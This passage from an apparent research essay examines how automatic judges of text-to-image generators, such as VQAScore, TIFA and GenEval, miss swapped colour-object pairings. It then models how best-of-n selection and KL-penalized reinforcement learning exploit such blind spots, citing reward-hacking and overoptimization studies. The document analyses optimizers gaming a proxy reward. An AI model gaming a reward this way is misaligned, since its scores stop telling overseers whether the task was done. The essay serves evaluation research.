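Hayes and colleagues wrote prompts for 27 kinds of error, including colour binding. They generated pictures with five open image generators and had people mark whether each picture contained the error. They counted a VQAScore of 0.9 or more as a pass. On prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, VQAScore agreed with people 57.7 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was highest for colour binding, at 84 per cent.

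VQAScore's 84 per cent agreement with people on colour binding may be no better than that of a judge that passed every picture. According to the human labels, the five generators got the colours right in 84 per cent of all the colour-binding pictures, so such a judge would have matched VQAScore on the full set. If VQAScore's figure covers only the filtered prompts, the success rates imply that passing everything would have scored between 73 and 80 per cent, and VQAScore did only somewhat better.

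Hayes and colleagues' own system, which uses questions about specific details such as "What color is the sheep?", agreed with people 67.4 per cent of the time on average. They also give an example where VQAScore would select the wrong picture. For a prompt about someone hitting a drum with sand on it, only one of five pictures showed the sand correctly. That picture had a VQAScore of 0.909, while two wrong pictures scored 0.954 and 0.967. Its CLIP score was the lowest of the five.

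*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of judges on misbinding. In it, image generators reconstruct photographs of two to four people from a reference picture of each person, a background and a long prompt. A typical error is to put one person's jacket or smile on someone else, which a measure of overall similarity can miss. Pictures from Seedream 4.5 were slightly closer to the originals than those from GPT-Image-1.5 on a CLIP-based measure (0.85 against 0.84). But by *MultiBind*'s own automatic measure, Seedream gave 36.1 per cent of people a face too much like someone else's, compared with 12.8 per cent for GPT-Image-1.5.

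To check the measure, people labelled 3,664 pairs, each consisting of a generated person and a person from the original photograph. Some labels recorded whether the generated person matched the right original, and the others whether they had been confused with a different one. Tian and colleagues then compared three automatic scores with the labels. Two came from the judge models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. The third came from specialist models that compare people one at a time, such as a face-recognition model for faces. For confusion, it is

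Δ = similarity(generated person A, original B) − similarity(original A, original B)

The subtraction serves the same purpose as the guessing baseline in the human experiments. If A and B wore similar jackets in the photograph, a generated A who resembles B is not evidence of a swap.

The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive pair above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

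| | Matches the right person: specialists | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Confused with another: specialists | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Appearance | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pose | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Expression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Tian and colleagues state that the specialists agreed better with people on all four properties. That holds for confusion, but Gemini was better at judging whether an expression matched the right person. On every property, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were worse at detecting confusion than at detecting a mismatch. Their scores fell by an average of 0.09 and 0.11 respectively, while the specialists' fell by 0.04. The two judges could often tell that a person looked wrong, but were less able to tell whose features the person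 had been given.

Newer models have since overtaken both judges, so these figures are a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026. Dedicated tools don't fully explain the specialists' lead, because the specialist for appearance and expression was itself a general model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that turns pictures into vectors. It beat GPT-5.2 on both properties, possibly because it compared cut-out pictures of single people and its score corrected for how alike they already were.

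## Checklists that test each requirement separately

Splitting a prompt into small requirements and testing each one separately makes the judge's task easier, and a failed test identifies the error. But depending on how the requirements are worded, they may no longer specify which colour belongs to which shape.

### Three checklists for one prompt

A feature checklist for "a red cube and a blue sphere" tests whether there is something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere. In logical notation, ∃x means "there is an object x such that" and ∧ means "and", so the checklist is

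∃x Red(x) ∧ ∃x Blue(x) ∧ ∃x Cube(x) ∧ ∃x Sphere(x)

A pair checklist tests for a red cube and a blue sphere:

∃x [Red(x) ∧ Cube(x)] ∧ ∃x [Blue(x) ∧ Sphere(x)]

An exclusive checklist adds that there is exactly one cube and exactly one sphere, written with ∃!:

∃x [Red(x) ∧ Cube(x)] ∧ ∃x [Blue(x) ∧ Sphere(x)] ∧ ∃!x Cube(x) ∧ ∃!x Sphere(x)

If there is a red cube and only one cube, that cube is red and there is no blue one.

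| Picture | Features | Pairs | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Blue cube, red sphere | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grey cube, grey sphere, red cone, blue cone | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cubes and spheres, each in both colours | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Two red cubes, one blue sphere | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Red cube, blue sphere, red cone | Pass | Pass | Pass |

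The swapped picture passes the feature checklist because different objects can satisfy each of the four conditions, so the red object does not have to be the cube. Combining the answers differently would not help. All four answers are "yes" for both the correct and swapped pictures, so any score calculated from them is the same for both.

If pictures contain only cubes and spheres in red or blue, there are four kinds of object and 16 possible combinations of kinds, including the empty picture. Seven of these combinations pass the feature checklist and four pass the pair checklist. Only one can pass the exclusive checklist, and only when the picture has exactly one object of each kind it contains.

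The red cone in the last row is a harder case. *TIAM* (2024), which presents a metric for image generators, uses the term "attribute leaking" for pictures where the right object has the requested attribute but something else wrongly has it too. A checklist could catch this by requiring that only the cube be red. But the prompt does not forbid other red objects, so that condition would also reject pictures most users would accept.

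### Questions about the picture

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, automated this kind of checklist. The language model GPT-3 extracts the elements of a prompt, such as objects, colours and activities, and writes two questions about each one. One question has the answer "yes" if the picture is right, and the other has the element itself as its answer. For a red dog, the colour questions are "is the dog red?" and "what color is the dog?" A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any on which the two models disagree. A visual question answering model then answers the rest from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers:

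TIFA score = correct answers / questions

Both colour questions mention the dog, so they test the pairing. For the running example, the same method might produce eight questions, two each about the cube, the sphere, red and blue. With accurate answers, the correct picture would score 8 out of 8. A blue cube with a blue sphere would score 6, and the swapped picture would score 4.

However, the model that answers the questions still has to match attributes to the right objects. If a picture shows a blue cube and a red sphere, a model that detects only that red and a cube are present will answer "yes" to "is the cube red?" The model that Hu and colleagues recommend agreed with people on 84.5 per cent of a sample of 1,029 questions. They also examined the questions that pictures failed and attributed fewer than a quarter of these failures to the answering model. Misbindings that the model overlooked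 count as correct answers, so this analysis leaves out the errors that an optimizer can exploit.

TIFA scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of how well 800 pictures matched their prompts, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Because the ratings cover every kind of error, the correlation does not measure how well TIFA detects swaps.

Separate questions can also produce contradictory answers, such as that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by arranging the questions in a graph. "Is there a motorcycle?" is the parent of "is the motorcycle blue?", and if the answer to the parent is no, the program counts the child as no too. With Google's PaLI model answering, this raised agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2 to 73.8 per cent. It made almost no difference to the correlation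 with people's ratings of whole pictures (0.571 with the graph and 0.570 without it).

The graph for the running example has four questions: is there a cube, is the cube red, is there a sphere, and is the sphere blue? The swapped picture passes only the two questions about shapes. A picture of a red cube with no sphere also passes two, so both score one half.

Cho and colleagues deliberately avoid questions like "is there a blue motorcycle?", which is the form of the pair checklist, because a "no" could mean either a missing motorcycle or a wrong colour. Splitting the question makes the error easier to diagnose and is harmless if the picture contains only one motorcycle. But suppose the prompt is "a red wooden cube" and the picture shows a red plastic cube and a blue wooden one. "Is the cube red?" and "is the cube wooden?" could both get a "yes", each because of a different cube. In logical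 notation,

∃x [Cube(x) ∧ Red(x)] ∧ ∃x [Cube(x) ∧ Wooden(x)]

does not imply

∃x [Cube(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Wooden(x)]

A single x ensures that all three properties belong to the same object, and the split questions have no such link.

These questions are also poor at catching unwanted extras. One prompt in Cho and colleagues' tests was for a sign with the words "no dogs". PaLI answered that the sign said this, but people answered that it did not, because they took the question to mean that the sign said only "no dogs". PaLI was generally too lenient. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 met 80.5 per cent of the requirements according to PaLI, but 59.1 per cent according to people. Much of the difference came from counting, lettering and subjective requirements such as "highly detailed". On colour questions, PaLI agreed with people 83.6 per cent of the time.

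### Finding the objects first

Another way to enforce the pairing is to cut out each object before checking its colour. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) does this in a benchmark of 553 prompts, on which many developers of image generators report scores. An object detector finds and outlines each object. The program crops the picture to that object, replaces the background with grey and passes the result to CLIP, which selects the best match from captions such as "a photo of a red bench", one for each possible colour. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

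CLIP is poor at matching colours to objects, but GenEval gives it only one object at a time. Ghosh and colleagues measured the benefit with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On prompts with two coloured objects, agreement between GenEval and people was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole picture and 0.49 when it was given the cropped and masked objects. Agreement between people was 0.65.

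With the pass mark that Ghosh and colleagues found best fitted the human judgements, an ordinary CLIPScore for the whole picture reached 0.47 on the same task. That is surprisingly high for a scorer that barely detects which colour belongs to which object, probably because many of the bad pictures lacked an object or a colour entirely, which CLIP can detect without any binding. The best generator they tested got only 35 per cent of these pictures right.

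GenEval also has gaps. Ghosh and colleagues describe checking the number of objects only for prompts about counting, so a picture with a red bench and an unwanted blue bench could presumably pass as "a red bench". If an object has holes, its outline may include the background visible through them, and CLIP may then assign the wrong colour. The detector recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in the COCO photographs, which do not include cubes or spheres.

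*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that accepts any object name. A multimodal model then answers a question about each crop, such as "What color is the dress?", without being given the expected colour. The program averages the results for all objects of the same kind, so if the prompt asks for a red cube, an image with one red cube and one blue cube would get only about half marks. This is a mild form of exclusion. But the program stores the requested colours under the object's name, so for "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs" it stores both colours under "chair". Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that this may blur the distinction between repeated objects.

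On 500 images, SANEval's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.222, and GenEval's at −0.030. SANEval's correlation fell to 0.104 when Pramanik and colleagues stopped rounding the average human rating. Testing each object separately is evidently not enough for good agreement with people.

### An evaluator that fell behind

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval still agreed with people. They collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators, with three people judging each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed for five of the generators, roughly in order of release.

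| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference (people minus GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were about right for the older generators and much too low for the newer ones. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image, while people slightly preferred Gemini. Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the detector, which was trained on COCO photographs, where toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms or in people's hands. When a newer generator correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. The detector worked better on older generators' pictures because they were more like the photographs.

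Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini, the pass rate in human judgments rose by 50.6 points, but GenEval's score rose by only 30.6 because the detector rejected correct pictures that looked unfamiliar. This drift differs from reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. It could happen even if no developer had optimized for GenEval. If a team did use the score as a training reward, the same fault could push its generator towards pictures that resemble COCO photographs.

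The 17.7-point gap is a net figure, so GenEval may also have accepted some wrong pictures. To produce that gap, it must have rejected at least about 19 per cent of Gemini's correct pictures, and more if it accepted any wrong ones. An evaluator that scores pictures too low overall can therefore still miss misbindings.

### How to combine the answers

GenEval had also become too easy for newer generators. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8 per cent of the pictures from each of the four best generators correct. GenEval 2 therefore has 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms.

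Qwen-Image achieved the best result with the more detailed prompts. People judged 85.3 per cent of atoms correct, but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts. These figures are consistent, because if each atom independently had an 85.3 per cent chance of being right, about 38 per cent of prompts would be entirely right. Kamath and colleagues note that many attribute errors came from prompts that gave different attributes to different objects. These results date from December 2025, so newer generators may do better.

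To score such pictures automatically, Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA, which asks one question per atom and uses the probability that the answering model gives to the right answer. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, there are two ways to average them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For one picture of the bicycles and cows, the model gave 0.99 to each of five correct answers and almost zero to both counts. The arithmetic mean of these seven scores is 0.71, but the geometric mean is 0.01, which better reflects that the picture doesn't match the prompt.

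Choosing between the arithmetic and geometric mean can change which picture scores higher. Suppose one picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is correct but slightly blurred, so each of its four answers gets 0.7. Another is sharp but has a blue cube, so it gets 0.99 three times and 0.01 once. The arithmetic mean is higher for the wrong picture (0.75 to 0.70), while the geometric mean is higher for the correct one (0.70 to 0.31).

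Even the geometric mean is lenient on long prompts. With ten atoms, nine answers at 0.99 and one at 0.01 still give a score of 0.63. This may help explain why Soft-TIFA's average for Gemini was 44.6 per cent when people passed 31.0 per cent of its pictures. The leniency matters if a team sets a pass mark or adds the score to other rewards. It does not affect the choice between pictures for the same prompt, because the geometric mean ranks them in the same order as the plain product.

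Soft-TIFA's colour questions take the form "What color are the bicycles?", so they test whether the colour is paired with the right object. But the word "a" is not one of the atoms it checks, so the prompt "a red cube" produces no question about whether there is only one cube.

Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people as the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the open model Qwen3-VL answered the questions, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, and 91.6% for TIFA. With GPT-4o answering, VQAScore was slightly ahead of Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% to 90.6%, so separate questions are not always better than a single one. However, VQAScore agreed less and less with people on generators released after its answering model, while Soft-TIFA's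 agreement declined much less.

These percentages overstate how useful the scores are for choosing among pictures, because they come from comparing pictures across prompts of very different difficulty. People passed 58 per cent of Gemini's pictures for three-atom prompts and 4 per cent for ten-atom prompts. Ranking Gemini's pictures by prompt length alone would score about 75. An optimizer compares pictures for the same prompt, so prompt length can't help it choose between them.

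*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) uses a stricter checklist to improve pictures. Its program converts the prompt into conditions on objects, attributes, counts, relations and exclusions, and normally accepts a picture only if all of them hold. If one fails, the program edits the picture or generates a new one. This raised the geometric Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.16 to 71.46 per cent, while choosing the best of 32 pictures with a judge model reached 41.60. These scores are automatic, so they are not comparable with the 35.8 per cent of prompts that people passed. If an attribute keeps failing, a multimodal model can overrule the checklist and accept it, which could let misbindings through. The model cannot overrule failed counts or exclusions.

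### True facts about the wrong person

Checklists for text can fail in the same way. FActScore, a metric for long answers, splits a text into short factual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia:

FActScore = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography by the language model Llama-13b-chat which said that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography scores 100 per cent, although no such person existed.

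A biography of Dick Hanley can get a perfect FActScore by combining true claims about different people with that name, but it is correct only if every claim is true of the same person. The questions about the red wooden cube have the same problem, because each answer could be about a different object.

Chiang and Lee's corrected metric, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that entry alone. To test it, they collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each language model five passages retrieved for a name, often about different people, and requested a biography. Annotators then checked 100 texts from each of three models:

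| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People it actually describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The scores are percentages, and the last two columns are averages per text. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims more accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

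An automatic version of D-FActScore, which uses GPT-3.5 to group the claims, ranked the models in the same order but missed many of the mergers. For Llama, FActScore and D-FActScore differed by 16.4 points with human annotators but by only 8.9 with the automatic version. The models are old and Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the numbers do not measure how often current models merge people in ordinary use. But the flaw in FActScore does not depend on the model.

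Checking claims against one person's entry does not test every relation between the claims. One of Chiang and Lee's examples is the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not explain the other, and neither metric tests for that error.

The same issue affects rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) notes that rubrics have become a popular source of training rewards. Suppose a rubric for a medical summary has separate criteria for naming each of two drugs and stating each of two doses. A summary that swaps the doses would meet every criterion. A criterion that specifies which dose goes with which drug would catch the error, if the judge can match the two.

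Gehrmann tested how well language-model judges can tell whether an article supports a summary. Across 7,793 examples, the judges matched the human labels 70 to 74 per cent of the time. That may understate their ability, since human annotators agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, so they probably share many errors, and adding a second judge would give less protection than it seems to. The test covers all kinds of unsupported statement, so it does not measure how often judges miss exchanged names or numbers. A swap test for text would measure this directly by exchanging two names in a correct summary and comparing the judge's scores before and after.

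## What optimization does with an evaluator that ignores pairing

What selection or training does with an evaluator that misses swapped colours depends on the swap margin between pictures:

m = r(correct picture) − r(swapped picture)

Both scores are for the same prompt. The policies and scores in the worked examples below are invented, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

### Equal scores for both pairings

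Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere". A generator draws the correct picture 30 per cent of the time, one with the colours swapped 30 per cent, and one missing a colour or a shape 40 per cent. The evaluator gives every complete picture 1 and every incomplete one 0, so m is zero. The average score is 0.60 and the accuracy is 0.30.

Best-of-4 selection returns an incomplete picture only if all four candidates are incomplete, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 0.026, so the average score rises to 0.97. But half of the complete pictures are swapped, so accuracy rises only to 0.49, and adding more candidates cannot raise it above 0.50.

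Selection also raised the share of swapped pictures from 30 to 49 per cent, although the evaluator does not prefer them to correct ones. Both kinds replaced incomplete pictures at the same rate. A team would wrongly conclude that selection had damaged binding if it counted only swapped pictures, or that selection had improved binding if it counted only correct ones. The ratio of correct to swapped pictures avoids both mistakes because it stayed at 1 to 1.

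An average margin of zero can also result from margins of opposite sign cancelling out. Suppose the evaluator scores the correct picture slightly higher on half of the prompts and the swapped one slightly higher on the rest. On the first half, best-of-4 returns a correct picture whenever it has drawn one, so accuracy is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. On the second half, it returns a correct picture only if it has drawn one and no swapped picture, so accuracy is 0.7⁴ − 0.4⁴ = 0.21. The average is again 0.49. With more candidates, accuracy approaches 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so a team has to check the margin on each prompt.

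### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀ gives the same result. For one prompt, the new policy π maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all outputs y and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

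r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide the probability of the correct picture by that of the swapped one:

π(correct) / π(swapped) = [π₀(correct) / π₀(swapped)] × exp(m / β)

If m is zero, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where they started. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this holds for every β. In the cube example, the best policy at β = 0.5 draws 46 per cent correct pictures, 46 per cent swapped and 8 per cent incomplete. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 changes these figures to 49, 49 and 1, which reduces the share of incomplete pictures but leaves correct and swapped ones equally common.

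*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. In this view, the reward from an evaluator that ignores pairing is like evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well, which leaves their relative odds unchanged.

### A generator that already favours the swap

Even odds between the correct and swapped pairings are a generous assumption for unusual prompts. Suppose that, given the prompt "a blue banana beside a yellow car", the generator draws the scene correctly 6 per cent of the time, a yellow banana and a blue car 54 per cent of the time, and something incomplete the other 40 per cent.

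Best-of-4 again raises the average score from 0.60 to 0.97. The share of accurate pictures rises from 6 to just under 10 per cent, and the share of swapped pictures rises from 54 to 88 per cent. Penalized reinforcement learning keeps the ratio of accurate to swapped pictures at 1 to 9, however small β is. A yellow banana earns no extra reward, so the bias comes entirely from the generator.

To overcome the bias, a positive margin must exceed β log 9, or about 2.2β, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 but only 0.022 at β = 0.01. In a more extreme case from GX-Chen and colleagues, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. With a weak penalty, then, the sign of even a tiny margin can determine whether the pairing is right. Best-of-n uses only the sign of the margin. If the evaluator favours the blue banana at all, best-of-4 gets the pairing right 22 per cent of the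 time and best-of-16 gets it right 63 per cent of the time.

### Training without an effective penalty

With no penalty, every mixture of correct and swapped pictures earns the maximum score, so the outcome depends on the route that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that has one adjustable number for each outcome and follows the slope of the average reward. When correct and swapped pictures score the same, their result becomes

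d/dt log[p(swapped) / p(correct)] = a × [p(swapped) − p(correct)]

Here, a is the amount by which a complete picture's score exceeds the current average. Optimization reinforces the more common outcome more strongly, so an initial bias grows.

For the banana prompt, following these equations until the average score reaches 0.97 cuts accuracy by more than half, to 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent of pictures swapped. Best-of-4 reached the same score but improved accuracy slightly, to almost 10 per cent, even though the evaluator ignores pairing in both cases.

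When a KL penalty is part of the objective, the best policy is the one derived above, which keeps the starting odds. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable even with a KL penalty. The drift also slows as incomplete pictures disappear, because *a* approaches zero. A real generator has no separate number for each outcome, so its drift could be faster or slower. Still, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in small models with pass-or-fail rewards. From all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety collapsed.

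A weak penalty gives little protection against this drift. A policy that draws only yellow bananas and blue cars diverges from the starting policy by log(1/0.54), or 0.6, while one that draws only the correct picture diverges by log(1/0.06), or 2.8. The penalty is therefore small when a policy just stops producing some of its original outputs, and much larger when it shifts to outputs that were originally rare. *ARMOR* (2026) gives this as the reason language models in its experiments could collapse onto shortcuts already present in the reference model.

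Both research groups propose changes to the reward that preserve a wider range of high-scoring outcomes. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that all high-scoring outputs become equally likely, and Sinha and colleagues divide an outcome's reward by how often it occurs. In the banana example, either change could raise accuracy to about one half, but going further would require an evaluator that distinguishes the two pairings. Even to reach one half, dividing by frequency requires a way to count the two pairings separately.

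### A wrong picture that scores higher

In the cube example, a slight preference for the swapped picture lowers accuracy from 0.30 to 0.21 under best-of-4, while the average score still rises to about 0.97.

The evaluator may also give its highest score to a kind of picture the generator seldom draws. Pictures with repeated objects can pass a checklist, and an evaluator that adds up evidence for each feature could score them above a correct picture. Suppose 1 per cent of the generator's pictures initially show cubes and spheres in both colours, and these score 1.1. Correct and swapped pictures still score 1 and initially make up 30 per cent each, and the other 39 per cent are incomplete.

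| Candidates | Average score | Correct pictures | Pictures with repeated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 47% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 43% | 15% |
| 64 | 1.05 | 26% | 47% |
| 256 | 1.09 | 4% | 92% |

The last row follows from 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 0.92, the chance that at least one of 256 candidates is of the repeated kind. Accuracy peaks at five candidates and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A test on 20 ordinary pictures would probably include no examples of the fault.

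The change is more abrupt with reinforcement learning. The repeated picture overtakes the correct one when β falls below 0.1 / log 30, or about 0.03. At β = 0.05, the best policy draws the repeated picture 11 per cent of the time. This rises to 71 per cent at β = 0.02 and 99.7 per cent at β = 0.01.

### A second reward breaks the tie

Developers often add a reward for visual appeal to the one for matching the prompt. If the matching score ignores pairing, the total reward favours whichever complete picture is more appealing. Suppose the prompt asks for a blue banana, but a yellow one looks more natural and scores 0.05 higher for appeal. The total margin is then −0.05, because the matching score is the same for both. Starting from even odds with β = 0.02, 8 per cent of the complete pictures would be correct. If appeal did not depend on pairing, half would be correct, and if the correct picture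 were more appealing by 0.05, 92 per cent would be.

Two selection experiments give some idea of the effect in practice. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, picked the best of 195 pictures from the generator Infinity-2B. Ma and colleagues had earlier done the same with 64 pictures from FLUX.1-dev. Both used the colour prompts of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark in which a BLIP model answers questions about each picture:

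| Score used for selection | Colour result, Infinity-2B | Colour result, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward, a human-preference model | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average rank on all three | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt, and selecting by it hardly changed the colour results, so on these prompts it seems to have favoured right and wrong colours about equally. Texture results fell more, from 0.61 to 0.58 for Infinity and from 0.63 to 0.58 for FLUX. Adding the aesthetic score to the other two also gave worse colour results than using ImageReward alone.

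CLIPScore could have produced its small gains while ignoring pairing, just by filtering out images with missing colours or objects. The gains are equally compatible with a small positive margin for correct pairings, because a single colour score does not separate missing features from swapped ones. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) found, however, that ranking DALL-E 3 images by CLIPScore left their match to the prompt the same or made it worse, whereas ranking by VQAScore kept improving it as the number of candidates grew.

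### How far each optimizer reaches

Best-of-n can return only what the generator draws, and it can multiply any output's probability by at most n. An exploit that the generator produces once in a million draws would appear in fewer than 0.03 per cent of best-of-256 results. The divergence from the starting policy is also at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for 4 candidates and 4.5 for 256. Riise and colleagues found that the best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each doubling of that number adds about the same amount to the score.

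Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. If the one-in-a-million picture scores 0.1 higher than a correct one, the best policy draws it 3.5 per cent of the time at β = 0.01 and almost always at β = 0.005. In practice, training can reward only pictures the policy has sampled, so it may never find this one. It is more likely to find it if intermediate pictures also score a little higher and lead the policy towards it.

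Gradient ascent follows the slope of the score, so it can find an exploit without sampling it first. By adjusting the generator's weights, it can lead the generator to produce pictures that the original would almost never produce. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps, that score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. The decline was barely visible at step 200. These scores measure general quality, so the result doesn't show whether misbinding increased.

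Gradient ascent on the starting noise is less drastic than training the generator, because it leaves the generator unchanged. Ma and colleagues found that on ImageNet it had no significant advantage over gradient-free search and required more computation. They also note that selecting among generated images keeps each one within what the generator has learned to produce, whereas extensive training on a CLIP or aesthetic reward can collapse its output to a single high-scoring type.

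Even a tightly limited optimizer can do serious harm if the evaluator overrates an output that the generator already produces often. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs. When the evaluator overrates two rare, poor outputs, selection first raises the true average quality from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the evaluator overrates the most common output instead, quality falls from the start, and even a tightly limited optimizer lowers it to 0.04. Overrating a yellow banana is an error of this second kind, because the generator already draws one more than half the time.

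### Theories of proxy rewards

The rise and fall in the repeated-features example has a counterpart in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the large model's score. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, its change under best-of-n followed

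R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall but needed a much larger divergence for the same effect, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimizers. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the large model's score at a given divergence.

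Exact indifference to pairing predicts that accuracy rises and levels off under best-of-n or a fully effective penalty, rather than rising and then falling. Gao and colleagues trace the decline to reward models that stop tracking quality when outputs become unusual, and they compare this to a reward that leaves out relevant features. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies such omissions and proves that, under its assumptions, optimization drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. The key assumption is that attributes compete for limited resources, so neglecting one frees resources for the others. Making the cube red takes nothing away from the blue sphere, so the theorem does not apply to a plain swap. It becomes relevant if correct pairing reduces something the reward does measure, such as how natural a banana looks.

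Skalse and colleagues reach a stricter verdict because they ask whether any harmful change of policy could raise the score. Moving from 30 per cent correct, 30 per cent swapped and 40 per cent incomplete outputs to 20 per cent correct and 80 per cent swapped would raise the score from 0.60 to 1 and lower accuracy from 0.30 to 0.20. An evaluator that ignores pairing is therefore hackable by their definition. They prove that practically every imperfect reward is hackable if the policy can mix outputs in any proportions. The exceptions are rewards that never vary and rewards that rank all policies as the true goal does. But their definition only requires that a harmful change exist, and best-of-n would never make this one.

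In their survey, Wang and colleagues come closer to predicting active harm. They argue that optimization pushes policies into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there. In the worked examples, equal scores for the two pairings are not enough to cause this harm. The swapped pairing also has to be easier for the generator to produce, which would show up in the generator's starting odds or in how it learns.

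### Predictions that an experiment could check

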